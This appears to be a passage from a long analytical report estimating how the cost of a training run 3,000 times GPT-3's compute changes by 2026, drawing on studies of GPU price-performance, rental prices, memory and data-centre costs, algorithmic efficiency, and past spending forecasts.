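AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found that the price of computing was falling at different rates for different number formats. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs, mostly from online shops. It discarded the lowest 5% of prices as flukes and fitted a trend to the cheapest compute that remained. The price of a 32-bit operation was falling tenfold in about 17 years. The same fall took 10 years for 16-bit operations and 5 years for the 16-bit multiply-and-add steps of Nvidia's new Tensor Cores, which are circuits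 built for machine learning. AI Impacts warned that the faster rates might be a "catching up" effect, as designers gave more of each chip to short formats. Prices also rose temporarily in 2017, when cryptocurrency miners were buying GPUs.

In 2022, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the launch-era prices and 32-bit speeds of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The compute a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years, growing about 33% a year. The chips that researchers actually used for machine learning improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI thought this partly reflected laboratories buying better chips than before. It found no clear difference between the 16-bit and 32-bit trends, though it had 16-bit data for only 91 chips. The 5-year figure from AI Impacts rested on only nine chips, by Epoch AI's count.

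Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found that speed per dollar grew 31.3% a year at 32 bits and 40.8% at 16 bits. They included Tensor Cores whenever a chip had them and used the 32-bit speed for chips without 16-bit circuits. This fairly records what buyers got, but the 16-bit growth includes a one-time gain of about tenfold in speed from the introduction of 16-bit circuits and then Tensor Cores.

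Epoch AI's newest series tries to remove the effect of number format by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score. The series covers 24 types of chip and weights each by spending on it in a given quarter. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation (90% interval: 36% to 66%). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave this rate in November 2026.

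Three years is a short period from which to project a trend, and growth over those years was very uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. A longer comparison gives the average some support. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which also works out at roughly 49% a year, although the P100 had no Tensor Cores.

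The table applies each rate to the $13.8 billion run for the six years from 2020 to 2026.

| Study and period | What it measures | Gain per year | Cost of the run in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2011–2020 | 32-bit speed | 15% | $6.1 billion |
| AI Impacts, 2015–2020 | 16-bit speed | 26% | $3.5 billion |
| AI Impacts, 2015–2020 | 16-bit speed, Tensor Cores | 58% | $0.9 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed | 33% | $2.5 billion |
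| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 32-bit speed | 31% | $2.7 billion |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed | 41% | $1.8 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Speed adjusted for format | 49% | $1.3 billion |

A forecaster in 2020 who had only the AI Impacts figures could have defended any price from $0.9 billion to $6.1 billion. The later studies narrow the range to $1.3 billion to $2.7 billion, but all three include data from years the forecaster would have been trying to predict.

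### Pricing GPT-3 again on newer chips

Six years on, we can check the projection by repeating Li's calculation with a newer chip, the H100. Its peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits. The calculation here assumes that training reaches 40% of this, or 396 trillion.

1. Divide GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by that speed. The answer is 794 million seconds, or about 220,000 chip-hours.
2. Multiply by a rent of $2 an hour, a round figure from the cheaper part of the market in 2025. GPT-3 then costs about $440,000.
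3. Multiply by 3,000. The large run costs about $1.3 billion.

By late 2026, $2 an hour was too low an estimate for renting an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October index of $2.74 for transactions with specialised cloud companies and a median advertised price of $3.53. At $2.74, GPT-3 costs about $600,000 and the large run costs $1.8 billion. At the advertised median, the large run costs $2.3 billion. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time on Amazon's cloud service, which raises the cost to $3.9 billion. The choice of supplier therefore changes the cost more than two years of average progress in computing prices would.

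The transaction price gives $1.8 billion, well below the $2.9 billion from a steady 30% annual trend. The estimates differ because the new calculation assumes that H100s run at 40% of their peak speed, while Li's 28 trillion FLOP per second was a quarter of the V100's peak. If H100s also ran at a quarter of their peak, the run would cost $2.9 billion, the same as the trend estimate. That match is partly luck, since a price of $2 an hour would lower the result to $2.1 billion. Still, a trend in peak speeds leaves out any improvement in how well developers use their chips, and there probably was one. The energy data for GPT-3 suggest that its V100s reached only about 17% of their peak.

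The newest chips would have made the run more expensive. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rent of a B300, a recent Blackwell chip, at $10.85 an hour on 28 November 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues list its speed as 4,500 trillion FLOP per second at 8 bits, which implies about 2,250 trillion at 16 bits. At 16 bits, a B300 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 but rents for four times as much. The large run would cost about $3.2 billion on B300s running at 40% of peak speed. The comparison is rough because the two rents come from different measures taken six weeks apart, but the gap is wide. Training at 8 bits would halve the cost to $1.6 billion if the lower precision did not harm the model.

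None of these rental prices is a firm quote for a project of this size, which needs 660 million H100-hours. To finish in 100 days, a developer would have to rent about 276,000 chips at once. In early 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis asked suppliers for just 64 chips, and half of them had none left.

### Gains from shorter numbers run out

Moving from 32-bit numbers to 16, then 8, then 4 makes a chip about eight times as fast even if nothing else about it improves. Spread over six years, this looks like growth of 41% a year. After 4 bits, only two halvings remain before each number is a single bit, and a model may stop learning properly well before that. Nvidia's measure of progress, known as Huang's law after its chief executive, mixes formats from 16 down to 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate, and they call further gains from lower precision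 implausible.

Designers have also shifted space on the chip from long number formats to short ones. Among Nvidia's top chips, speed at 64 bits, which many scientific simulations need, peaked with the H100 in 2022, and the B300 has very few 64-bit circuits. Shifting this space is also a one-time gain, but the B300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so designers can still get more than the usual doubling in speed from halving the number of bits when they prioritize the shorter format.

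Epoch AI adjusted its 49% for number format, which removes most of this problem and makes the figure more useful for projection than an unadjusted trend. The adjustment does not remove gains from circuits like Tensor Cores, which speed up one kind of calculation at the expense of others. Someone projecting to 2032 would do better to use a rate from a fixed format, such as 31% or 33% a year, than one that already includes several doublings from shorter numbers. They could then add at most one or two such doublings.

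### Scarcity raises rents while chips improve

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Until late 2025, most people in the market had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, and some holders of old contracts renewed them at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells price data, so it has a stake in the market, but it bases its price index on a monthly survey of more than 100 participants.

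Later reports also show rental prices rising. In October 2026, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's figures for the increase since January: 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, an H100 with more memory. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median advertised price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while prices for older groups changed little or fell. Part of that rise may come from a change in which chips were advertised, because the newest group includes both the B200 and a much cheaper gaming card.

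In the worked example, the shortage raised the cost of the same job on the same chip from $1.1 billion at the October 2025 contract price to $1.8 billion at the transaction price a year later. By Epoch AI's count, chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, but buyers wanted more compute than the industry could deliver and were willing to pay for it. SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return five to ten times their cost, rents can rise a long way before customers stop renting. The same willingness to pay lets Nvidia keep part of each improvement as profit, which also slows the fall in purchase prices.

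A shortage doesn't disprove a long-term trend. Cryptocurrency miners also pushed up GPU prices in 2017, and the trend that AI Impacts fitted for 32-bit compute was about the same with or without the years after 2016. But a developer that must train in a particular year pays that year's price, and a smooth curve doesn't show short-term price increases.

### When memory becomes the main cost

Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor, rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The estimate is based on the parts in chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. With every component cost at the edge of its plausible range, the later share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%. The logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, account for only 13%. Halving their cost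 would reduce the total component cost by 6 or 7%, while a 20% rise in memory prices would increase it by nearly twice as much.

Spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to memory. Some of the growth in memory's share reflects more memory per chip rather than higher prices. The first H100 had 80 gigabytes, and the B300 has 270. The 63% is a share of what the parts cost, not of what a customer pays, which includes Nvidia's large margin. Epoch AI notes that the figure also excludes networking, cooling and everything else outside the chip.

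Prices of ordinary memory jumped after the period those data cover. SemiAnalysis reports that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types were on course to reach four and five times their levels of a year earlier. Server makers then raised the price of AI servers by much more than their own costs rose. Some operators delayed or dropped planned clusters because the returns no longer looked good enough, which kept chips off the rental market and helped push rents up. A projection based on chip speeds would not have predicted any of these changes.

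Memory may not remain the main supply constraint. Epoch AI expects the most advanced chip factories to become a more serious bottleneck as Nvidia and others move their next designs to the same manufacturing process.

### The data centre and its power

Epoch AI has modelled the costs of a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, filled with Blackwell servers. According to its summary in *The finances of AI*, the data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the upfront cost spread over the life of the equipment and a return on capital included, the total is $8.5 billion a year, of which servers account for 60%. The upfront cost is uncertain. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia, which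 was probably thinking of future, more expensive chips.

Servers make up 60% of the cost of compute, so halving their price for the same speed and power use would cut that cost by 30%. The rest of the building need not keep costs high for long, though. The 16-bit speed per watt of Nvidia's top chips has grown by 55% a year, faster than their speed per dollar, so each new generation fits more compute into the same gigawatt and lowers the building cost per unit of compute.

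The model's inputs put the electricity bill at about $590 million a year:

1 million kW × 1.14 for cooling and other overheads × 71% average use × 8,760 hours × 8.34 cents ≈ $590 million

Electricity is 7% of the annual cost, so even a doubling of its price would matter less than how long the servers last. The annual cost would be $13 billion if the servers had to be replaced after three years, and $7 billion if they lasted seven. Owners therefore benefit from a chip shortage, which keeps old machines worth running, and lose from rapid progress in chips, which makes their existing machines lose value sooner.

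The same model gives a rough estimate of how far rents have risen above costs. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 GB300 chips, so a gigawatt would power 480,000. Dividing the annual cost of $8.5 billion by the hours those chips could run in a year gives about $2 per chip-hour, a fifth of the B300's rent in November 2026. At that rate, the 3,000-fold run would cost an owner about $0.6 billion. The estimate mixes two versions of the Blackwell chip and assumes no idle time, but even if the true cost were twice as high, owning would still be much cheaper than renting at the peak of a shortage.

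Getting enough power in one place is harder than paying for it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts would take about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. American companies favour states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and lighter regulation. Epoch AI's cost model assumes that the local grid supplies all the power, and a company that has to build its own power station will pay more for the site. According to SemiAnalysis, AI demand has driven up the price of gas turbines. Servers in Epoch AI's model cost about $425 million a month whether or not they are running, so waiting six weeks for a grid connection costs about as much as a year's electricity.

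Existing sites could run the example project. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could finish the run in about 18 days at 40% of peak. Power is more likely to limit how many such projects can run at once and how soon the next generation of chips can replace the current one.

### Signs that the trend has broken

One year without growth in performance per dollar is weak evidence that the trend has slowed. Epoch AI's series hardly moved for the first year and a half, then caught up when Blackwell chips arrived. To show a slowdown, growth would have to stay low for longer than a chip generation and remain low after the new chips accounted for most spending. The comparison should use performance per dollar in the same number format, since a chip that is twice as fast only because it uses half as many bits per number does not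 continue the trend.

Rents on old chips help distinguish a shortage from a lasting change. In a normal market, the H100 gets cheaper as newer chips spread, and the newer chips cost less per operation. In late 2026 neither was true. If new supply arrives and H100 rents fall back below $2, a shortage caused the rises of 2026. If the B300 and its successors are widely available and still cost more per 16-bit operation than an H100, better chips are no longer making computing cheaper for the people who rent them.

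The price of memory per gigabyte is worth tracking separately, because memory's share of component costs also rises when designers add more of it. The gap between chips sold and chips switched on is worth tracking too. Epoch AI counts sales, so its measure of performance per dollar would keep rising even if new chips sat in warehouses waiting for power. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If that time lengthens while chip sales keep growing, the price of usable compute will rise before any index of chip prices reflects it.

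Counting only FLOP can also hide progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. Slower growth in FLOP per dollar may therefore mean that designers are spending more of the budget on memory and connections, which makes trained models cheaper to run but does less to lower the price of a training run like GPT-3's.

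## Projecting savings from better algorithms

Better chips lower the price of each operation in a training run, and algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed for a given result. Researchers disagree far more about the speed of algorithmic progress than about chips. By their best estimates, the $13.8 billion project would cost between a few thousand dollars and about $200 million after six years.

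### Measuring progress at a fixed score

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a test and a target score, finding the least compute that reached that score in each year, and fitting a constant yearly rate to the results. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image recognition. The target was AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet was the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from public code and counted the operations each one needed to match it. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Most of the saving came from faster learning, since the 2019 network needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many operations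 per pass.

The estimated gain depends on how it is measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The rate also varies between tasks. The halving time was 17 months for a harder ImageNet score but six months for machine translation. Hernandez and Brown warn that they had few data points, all from tasks that had attracted heavy investment and were known to have improved a lot.

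Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so their estimate leaves out savings from making each operation cheaper through better chips, shorter number formats and software that uses more of a chip's capacity. The cost in dollars can therefore fall much faster than the operation count. Entrants in a public contest cut the cost of reaching the harder ImageNet score from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, while Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for that score fell only tenfold.

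*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate for language models. Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law to these results, which is a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or compute, and extended it to capture improvement over time. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14). That is a 2.8-fold saving each year, which people usually round to three. They also found that growth in compute had improved language models more than better algorithms had.

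### Newer estimates and their range

Language models now reach top scores on most tests within a year or two, so it is hard to follow one score for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Each model has one number for its capability and each test one for its difficulty, and the gap between them predicts the model's score. They then split capability into two parts:

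capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from using more compute with the same method, and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of freely available models, because models within a generation share a method and differ mainly in size. On average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives the natural logarithm of the yearly saving, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

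The weak point of the estimate is k, which represents how much extra compute helps. The first two generations of Llama imply fivefold and fourfold yearly savings, but the third implies a 20-fold saving, and nobody on the team could explain the difference. When k is small, extra compute seems to help little, so the calculation attributes more of the improvement to better methods. The estimates range from no saving to a 50-fold saving per year.

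Anson Ho, the lead author of both studies, reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Including their error bars, the published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This guess covers all training, including the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or teach it to reason step by step. Ho also acknowledges a serious flaw in the 2024 study, which assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could reduce the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

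OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. According to Epoch AI, the gap implies that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance two- to fivefold a year. This estimate is based on only one pair of models and one exam, but it does not depend on an elaborate statistical model.

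### The example project with both savings

Savings on chips and algorithms multiply. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor a each year, the earlier price formula, in which g is the yearly growth in compute per dollar, becomes

price after t years = price today ÷ ((1 + g) × a)ᵗ

The target is now the performance that 2020's methods would have reached with 3,000 times GPT-3's compute, rather than a fixed number of operations. Nobody trained such a model in 2020, so the target is itself an extrapolation.

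If chips get 30% cheaper each year and nothing else changes, the project would cost $2.9 billion in 2026. If better algorithms also halve the cost every 16 months, six years of halving would divide that figure by another 22.6, leaving $126 million. If algorithms instead cut the cost threefold each year, the $2.9 billion would be divided by 3⁶, or 729, leaving $3.9 million.

| Yearly saving from algorithms | Source of the rate | Compute needed in 2026, as a multiple of GPT-3's | Cost in 2026 |
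|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cheaper chips only | 3,000 | $2.9 billion |
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown | 133 | $126 million |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 4.1 | $3.9 million |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 0.06 | $61,000 |
| 10-fold | Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 0.003 | $2,900 |

Whether machine learning can afford the project depends almost entirely on which row is right. Very few organisations could pay $2.9 billion for one training run. A well-funded company or a national research programme could pay $126 million, and $3.9 million is less than the reference price of GPT-3. The uncertainty within a single study matters just as much. Ho and colleagues' interval of 5 to 14 months gives a price anywhere from about $130,000 to $81 million, while the later hardware studies differed by only a factor of two.

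The last two rows are hard to believe. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, a run with a third of one per cent of GPT-3's compute would match a run with 3,000 times GPT-3's compute using 2020 methods. High rates like this come mostly from recent models near the frontier. They may describe a year or two of progress there, but that does not justify compounding them from 2020 and applying them to a tiny training run.

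### Gwern's projection for 2038

In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern applied the same reasoning to a far larger project. Gwern guessed that GPT-3's prediction error was about twice that of a human reader and asked how much compute would halve it. On GPT-3's scaling curve, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.048, so halving the error takes about 2.2 million times as much compute. That would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. Using Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, Gwern counted 14 halvings over 18 years and estimated a cost of $1 billion in 2038.

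The arithmetic is close enough, but Gwern misread the rate. The footnote describes it as the fall in cost "net of hardware & algorithmic progress", as if it included cheaper chips. Hernandez and Brown counted only operations. They compared the result with hardware progress as a separate trend and said that the two multiply.

The projection therefore leaves out 18 years of better chips. If compute per dollar grew 30% a year, compute would become 112 times cheaper over that time, and the bill in 2038 would be about $8 million instead of roughly $1 billion. The price would fall to $1 billion around the end of 2031, or in late 2026 with the threefold rate for language models.

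On its own assumptions, the projection was too pessimistic by a factor of about 100, but those assumptions are doubtful. Gwern found hardly any data on how well people predict text and called the extrapolation irresponsible. Text is also partly unpredictable, so later scaling laws include a minimum error that no amount of compute can remove, and the target may be unreachable.

The 16-month rate also may not apply to a goal that nobody has reached. Hernandez and Brown could measure progress on AlexNet's score only after AlexNet had achieved it. They argue that efficiency often improves faster before a first success. For example, they think that enlarging an early game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo, which beat top professionals at the board game Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. If they are right, the goal could become affordable sooner than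 it would at the measured rate. But it could also take longer if most of the measured progress came from a few changes that developers have already made.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these projections assume that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023.

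First they took a small modern Transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components each reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, the older type of network for language, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for untested changes, such as better training data, raised the total to about 76, which still left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

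They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted this curve to the best results at each level of compute:

error above the minimum = A × compute^(−α)

α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. A larger α means error falls faster as compute grows, so the Transformer's advantage widens with scale. Setting the two curves equal shows that the saving is proportional to compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093, or 0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the saving about 1.9 times larger. The saving rose from about eightfold to 29-fold within the experiments. Extrapolating the curves to a large 2023 training run gives a 352-fold saving.

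The other change that matters more at large scale is in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised enlarging models much faster than their training data, but the Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow at the same rate. At the scale of 2023, this correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and all the remaining changes cut it by a further factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, the example project would cost about $33 million in 2026.

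Small projects have gained much less. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total saving at about 20-fold over the 11 years of the study, or only 1.3-fold a year. By comparison, Moore's law, the traditional doubling of chip performance every two years, would bring a 32-fold gain in a decade. A university group that planned its research around a threefold yearly saving would soon run short of compute. It would also struggle to find the next Transformer, because an invention that matters greatly at large scale may look unremarkable in the experiments the group can run.

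The measured rate also depends on which older method is the baseline. If developers keep training the same kind of modern Transformer with more compute each year, their methods seem to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

The example project has the same difficulty. It starts from GPT-3's methods, which already included the Transformer, so the 352-fold gain does not apply. Balancing parameters and data better would still save money, but how much depends on the balance its developers would have chosen in 2020. If they had followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues exactly, the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues imply a saving of about 370-fold, cutting the $2.9 billion cost to $8 million. If they had kept GPT-3's ratio of data to parameters, the saving would be only about fivefold, and the project would still cost about $600 million.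 Both estimates extrapolate the formulas far beyond the data behind them.

### How far to trust the scale result

Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying them to the largest models means extending the curves by at least five powers of ten. To test how sensitive their result is, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which includes the 22,000-fold gain they had set out to explain. They also note that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as Transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

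The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is therefore much better supported than the figure of 3,360. In the usual model, capability is algorithm quality multiplied by training compute, so doubling either one has the same effect at any scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the case against this model conclusive, which is more than the evidence here supports. The paper contrasts the model with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Real progress probably lies between the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lacked the data to test whether the benefit of better algorithms depends on scale, and assumed that it does not.

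Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Improvements that need more scale cannot easily explain this, but better training data could.

### Savings that come from better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. He compares Meta's Llama 2, trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Alibaba's newer Qwen3, trained mostly on large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He suspects that Llama 2 would answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but no test covers them. If he is right, part of the measured saving comes from training models on material closer to the tests.

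Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text saved a factor of 12, and the same change in recipe saved a factor of 3.7. Together they saved a factor of about 15, much less than the product of the two. This is equivalent to a factor of 1.57 a year, and at that rate the example project would cost $190 million in 2026.

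This supports the claim that small projects gain less than the usual threefold rate. Patel and Han say their figure is low because some improvements help only larger models, their tests were easy, and they did not try artificial data or newly collected text. They also think better recipes helped mainly by stopping large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment with small models cannot show. On the other hand, careful filtering may help small models more than large ones. A large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text, and training it on a small, clean collection means repeating the same pages many times. Most of the collections in the experiment were also selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers cannot keep improving that selection forever.

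If better data explains much of the saving, counting only compute understates the cost of reproducing old results, because someone has to pay for the data. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and related costs, and that Surge AI, a company that sells human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. The original developer's spending has shifted from compute to data more than it has fallen. Later developers can avoid some of this cost when the data is released to the public for free.

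### Cheaper repetition and a more expensive frontier

The cost of reaching an old result can fall while the cost of using the best model rises. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found both trends in the price of running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year. The paper attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, after limiting the comparison to freely available models to exclude the effect of changing competition and adjusting for cheaper hardware. Over the same period, the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because these models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered.

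The threefold rate in *The Price of Progress* is for the cost of using a model. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating its match with the threefold rate for training as evidence. The post attributes the fall in running costs mostly to the distillation of small models from larger ones. Distillation also makes training appear to need less compute than it does if the calculation leaves out the larger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed only 3% of BERT's training compute, a figure that excludes the compute needed to train BERT first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models for this reason.

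Frontier developers have mostly used better algorithms to build more capable systems rather than to cut spending. Between 2012 and 2018, by the figures in Hernandez and Brown, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold while algorithms became 25 times more efficient. Matching the largest runs of 2018 with 2012 methods would therefore have taken 7.5 million times as much compute as the largest runs of 2012 used. A developer that still spent $13.8 billion on a run in 2026 would also get far more for its money than in 2020. With cheaper chips, and if the compute needed for a given result halved every 16 months, the same result would have cost 109 times as much in 2020. If the compute needed instead fell by a factor of three every year, it would have cost about 3,500 times as much. The developer's competitors would have the same chips and many of the same methods, so these gains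 would not make it cheaper to stay ahead of them.

A laboratory with only GPT-3's reference price to spend cannot repeat a result that cost $13.8 billion in 2020 until the cost falls 3,000-fold. If chips improve by 30% a year, this takes about six years with a threefold yearly saving from algorithms, eight years at the 2.1-fold rate, and eleven at the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured in small models.

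## Checking the bill against what developers spend and can raise

A developer that wants the result before prices fall has to find the money. Even before GPT-3, forecasters were asking how long developers could keep doing that, and enough time has passed to check their answers.

### Forecasts of when the money would run out

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5 times a year. They expected cost to limit this growth eventually, but cautioned against being confident that it would stop soon. Growth soon slowed sharply. GPT-3 appeared two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that topped their chart, and used only about twice as much compute. At the 3.4-month rate, it would have used more than 500 times as much.

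*Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey's reply for AI Impacts that summer, estimated how fast spending would have to grow to sustain the trend. Compute per run was growing tenfold in about a year, while the price of compute took between 4 and 12 years to fall tenfold, so spending on the largest run had to grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, depending on how much a sponsor could spend. He was right that it could not last, but a lack of money did not end it. GPT-3 cost about $5 million, and several companies could have paid a hundred times that.

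Andy Jones made this point in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a July 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. The largest technology companies together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so a project a hundred times the size of GPT-3 needed little more than a decision by their executives. Jones was right about the budgets, but he expected such projects within months and they took longer. Doubling the amortised cost of GPT-4's final run to approximate rent gives about $80 million in 2023, or 17 times the reference price.

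Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra assumed that a developer would pay about $1 billion for a single run by 2025, and that this sum would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. On that path, a run would cost $13.8 billion around 2033. The starting figure was too high by a factor of about two, if the published estimates are right, but costs have grown much faster than the 41% a year Cotra assumed.

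Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the 3.4-month trend in a report that reused the title *AI and Compute*. They calculated that if the trend continued, training one model would soon cost more than the output of the United States. They expected growth to slow because of the cost, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of making so many chips work together. Their arithmetic is sound. Six years of growth at that rate from GPT-3 would multiply compute by 2.4 million, and with chips improving by 30% a year, a training run in 2026 would cost about $2.3 trillion. But the trend had already broken, so their calculation was a poor guide to how far spending could rise at a slower rate.

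### What single runs have cost

That slower rate comes from Cottier and colleagues, who found that the amortised cost of the most expensive final runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 onwards. At that rate, the cost would rise from $4.6 million in 2020 to about $880 million in 2026, then reach 1,000 times the reference price in 2028 and 3,000 times in 2029.

The date doesn't depend much on the starting point. If costs grow at the same rate from GPT-4's $80 million in early 2023, they also reach $13.8 billion in 2029. The growth rate matters more. Cottier and colleagues gave a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, which puts the date for a project costing 3,000 times as much as GPT-3 anywhere from the end of 2027 to about 2032.

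No publicly known training run has cost 1,000 times as much as GPT-3. One of the highest published estimates is Epoch AI's figure of about $490 million for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. That is about 107 times GPT-3's price, a little above the trend. Larger runs may have taken place since then without becoming publicly known, because developers rarely disclose what a run costs, and outsiders can estimate it only if they can work out how many chips the developer used and for how long.

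### Final runs are a small part of research budgets

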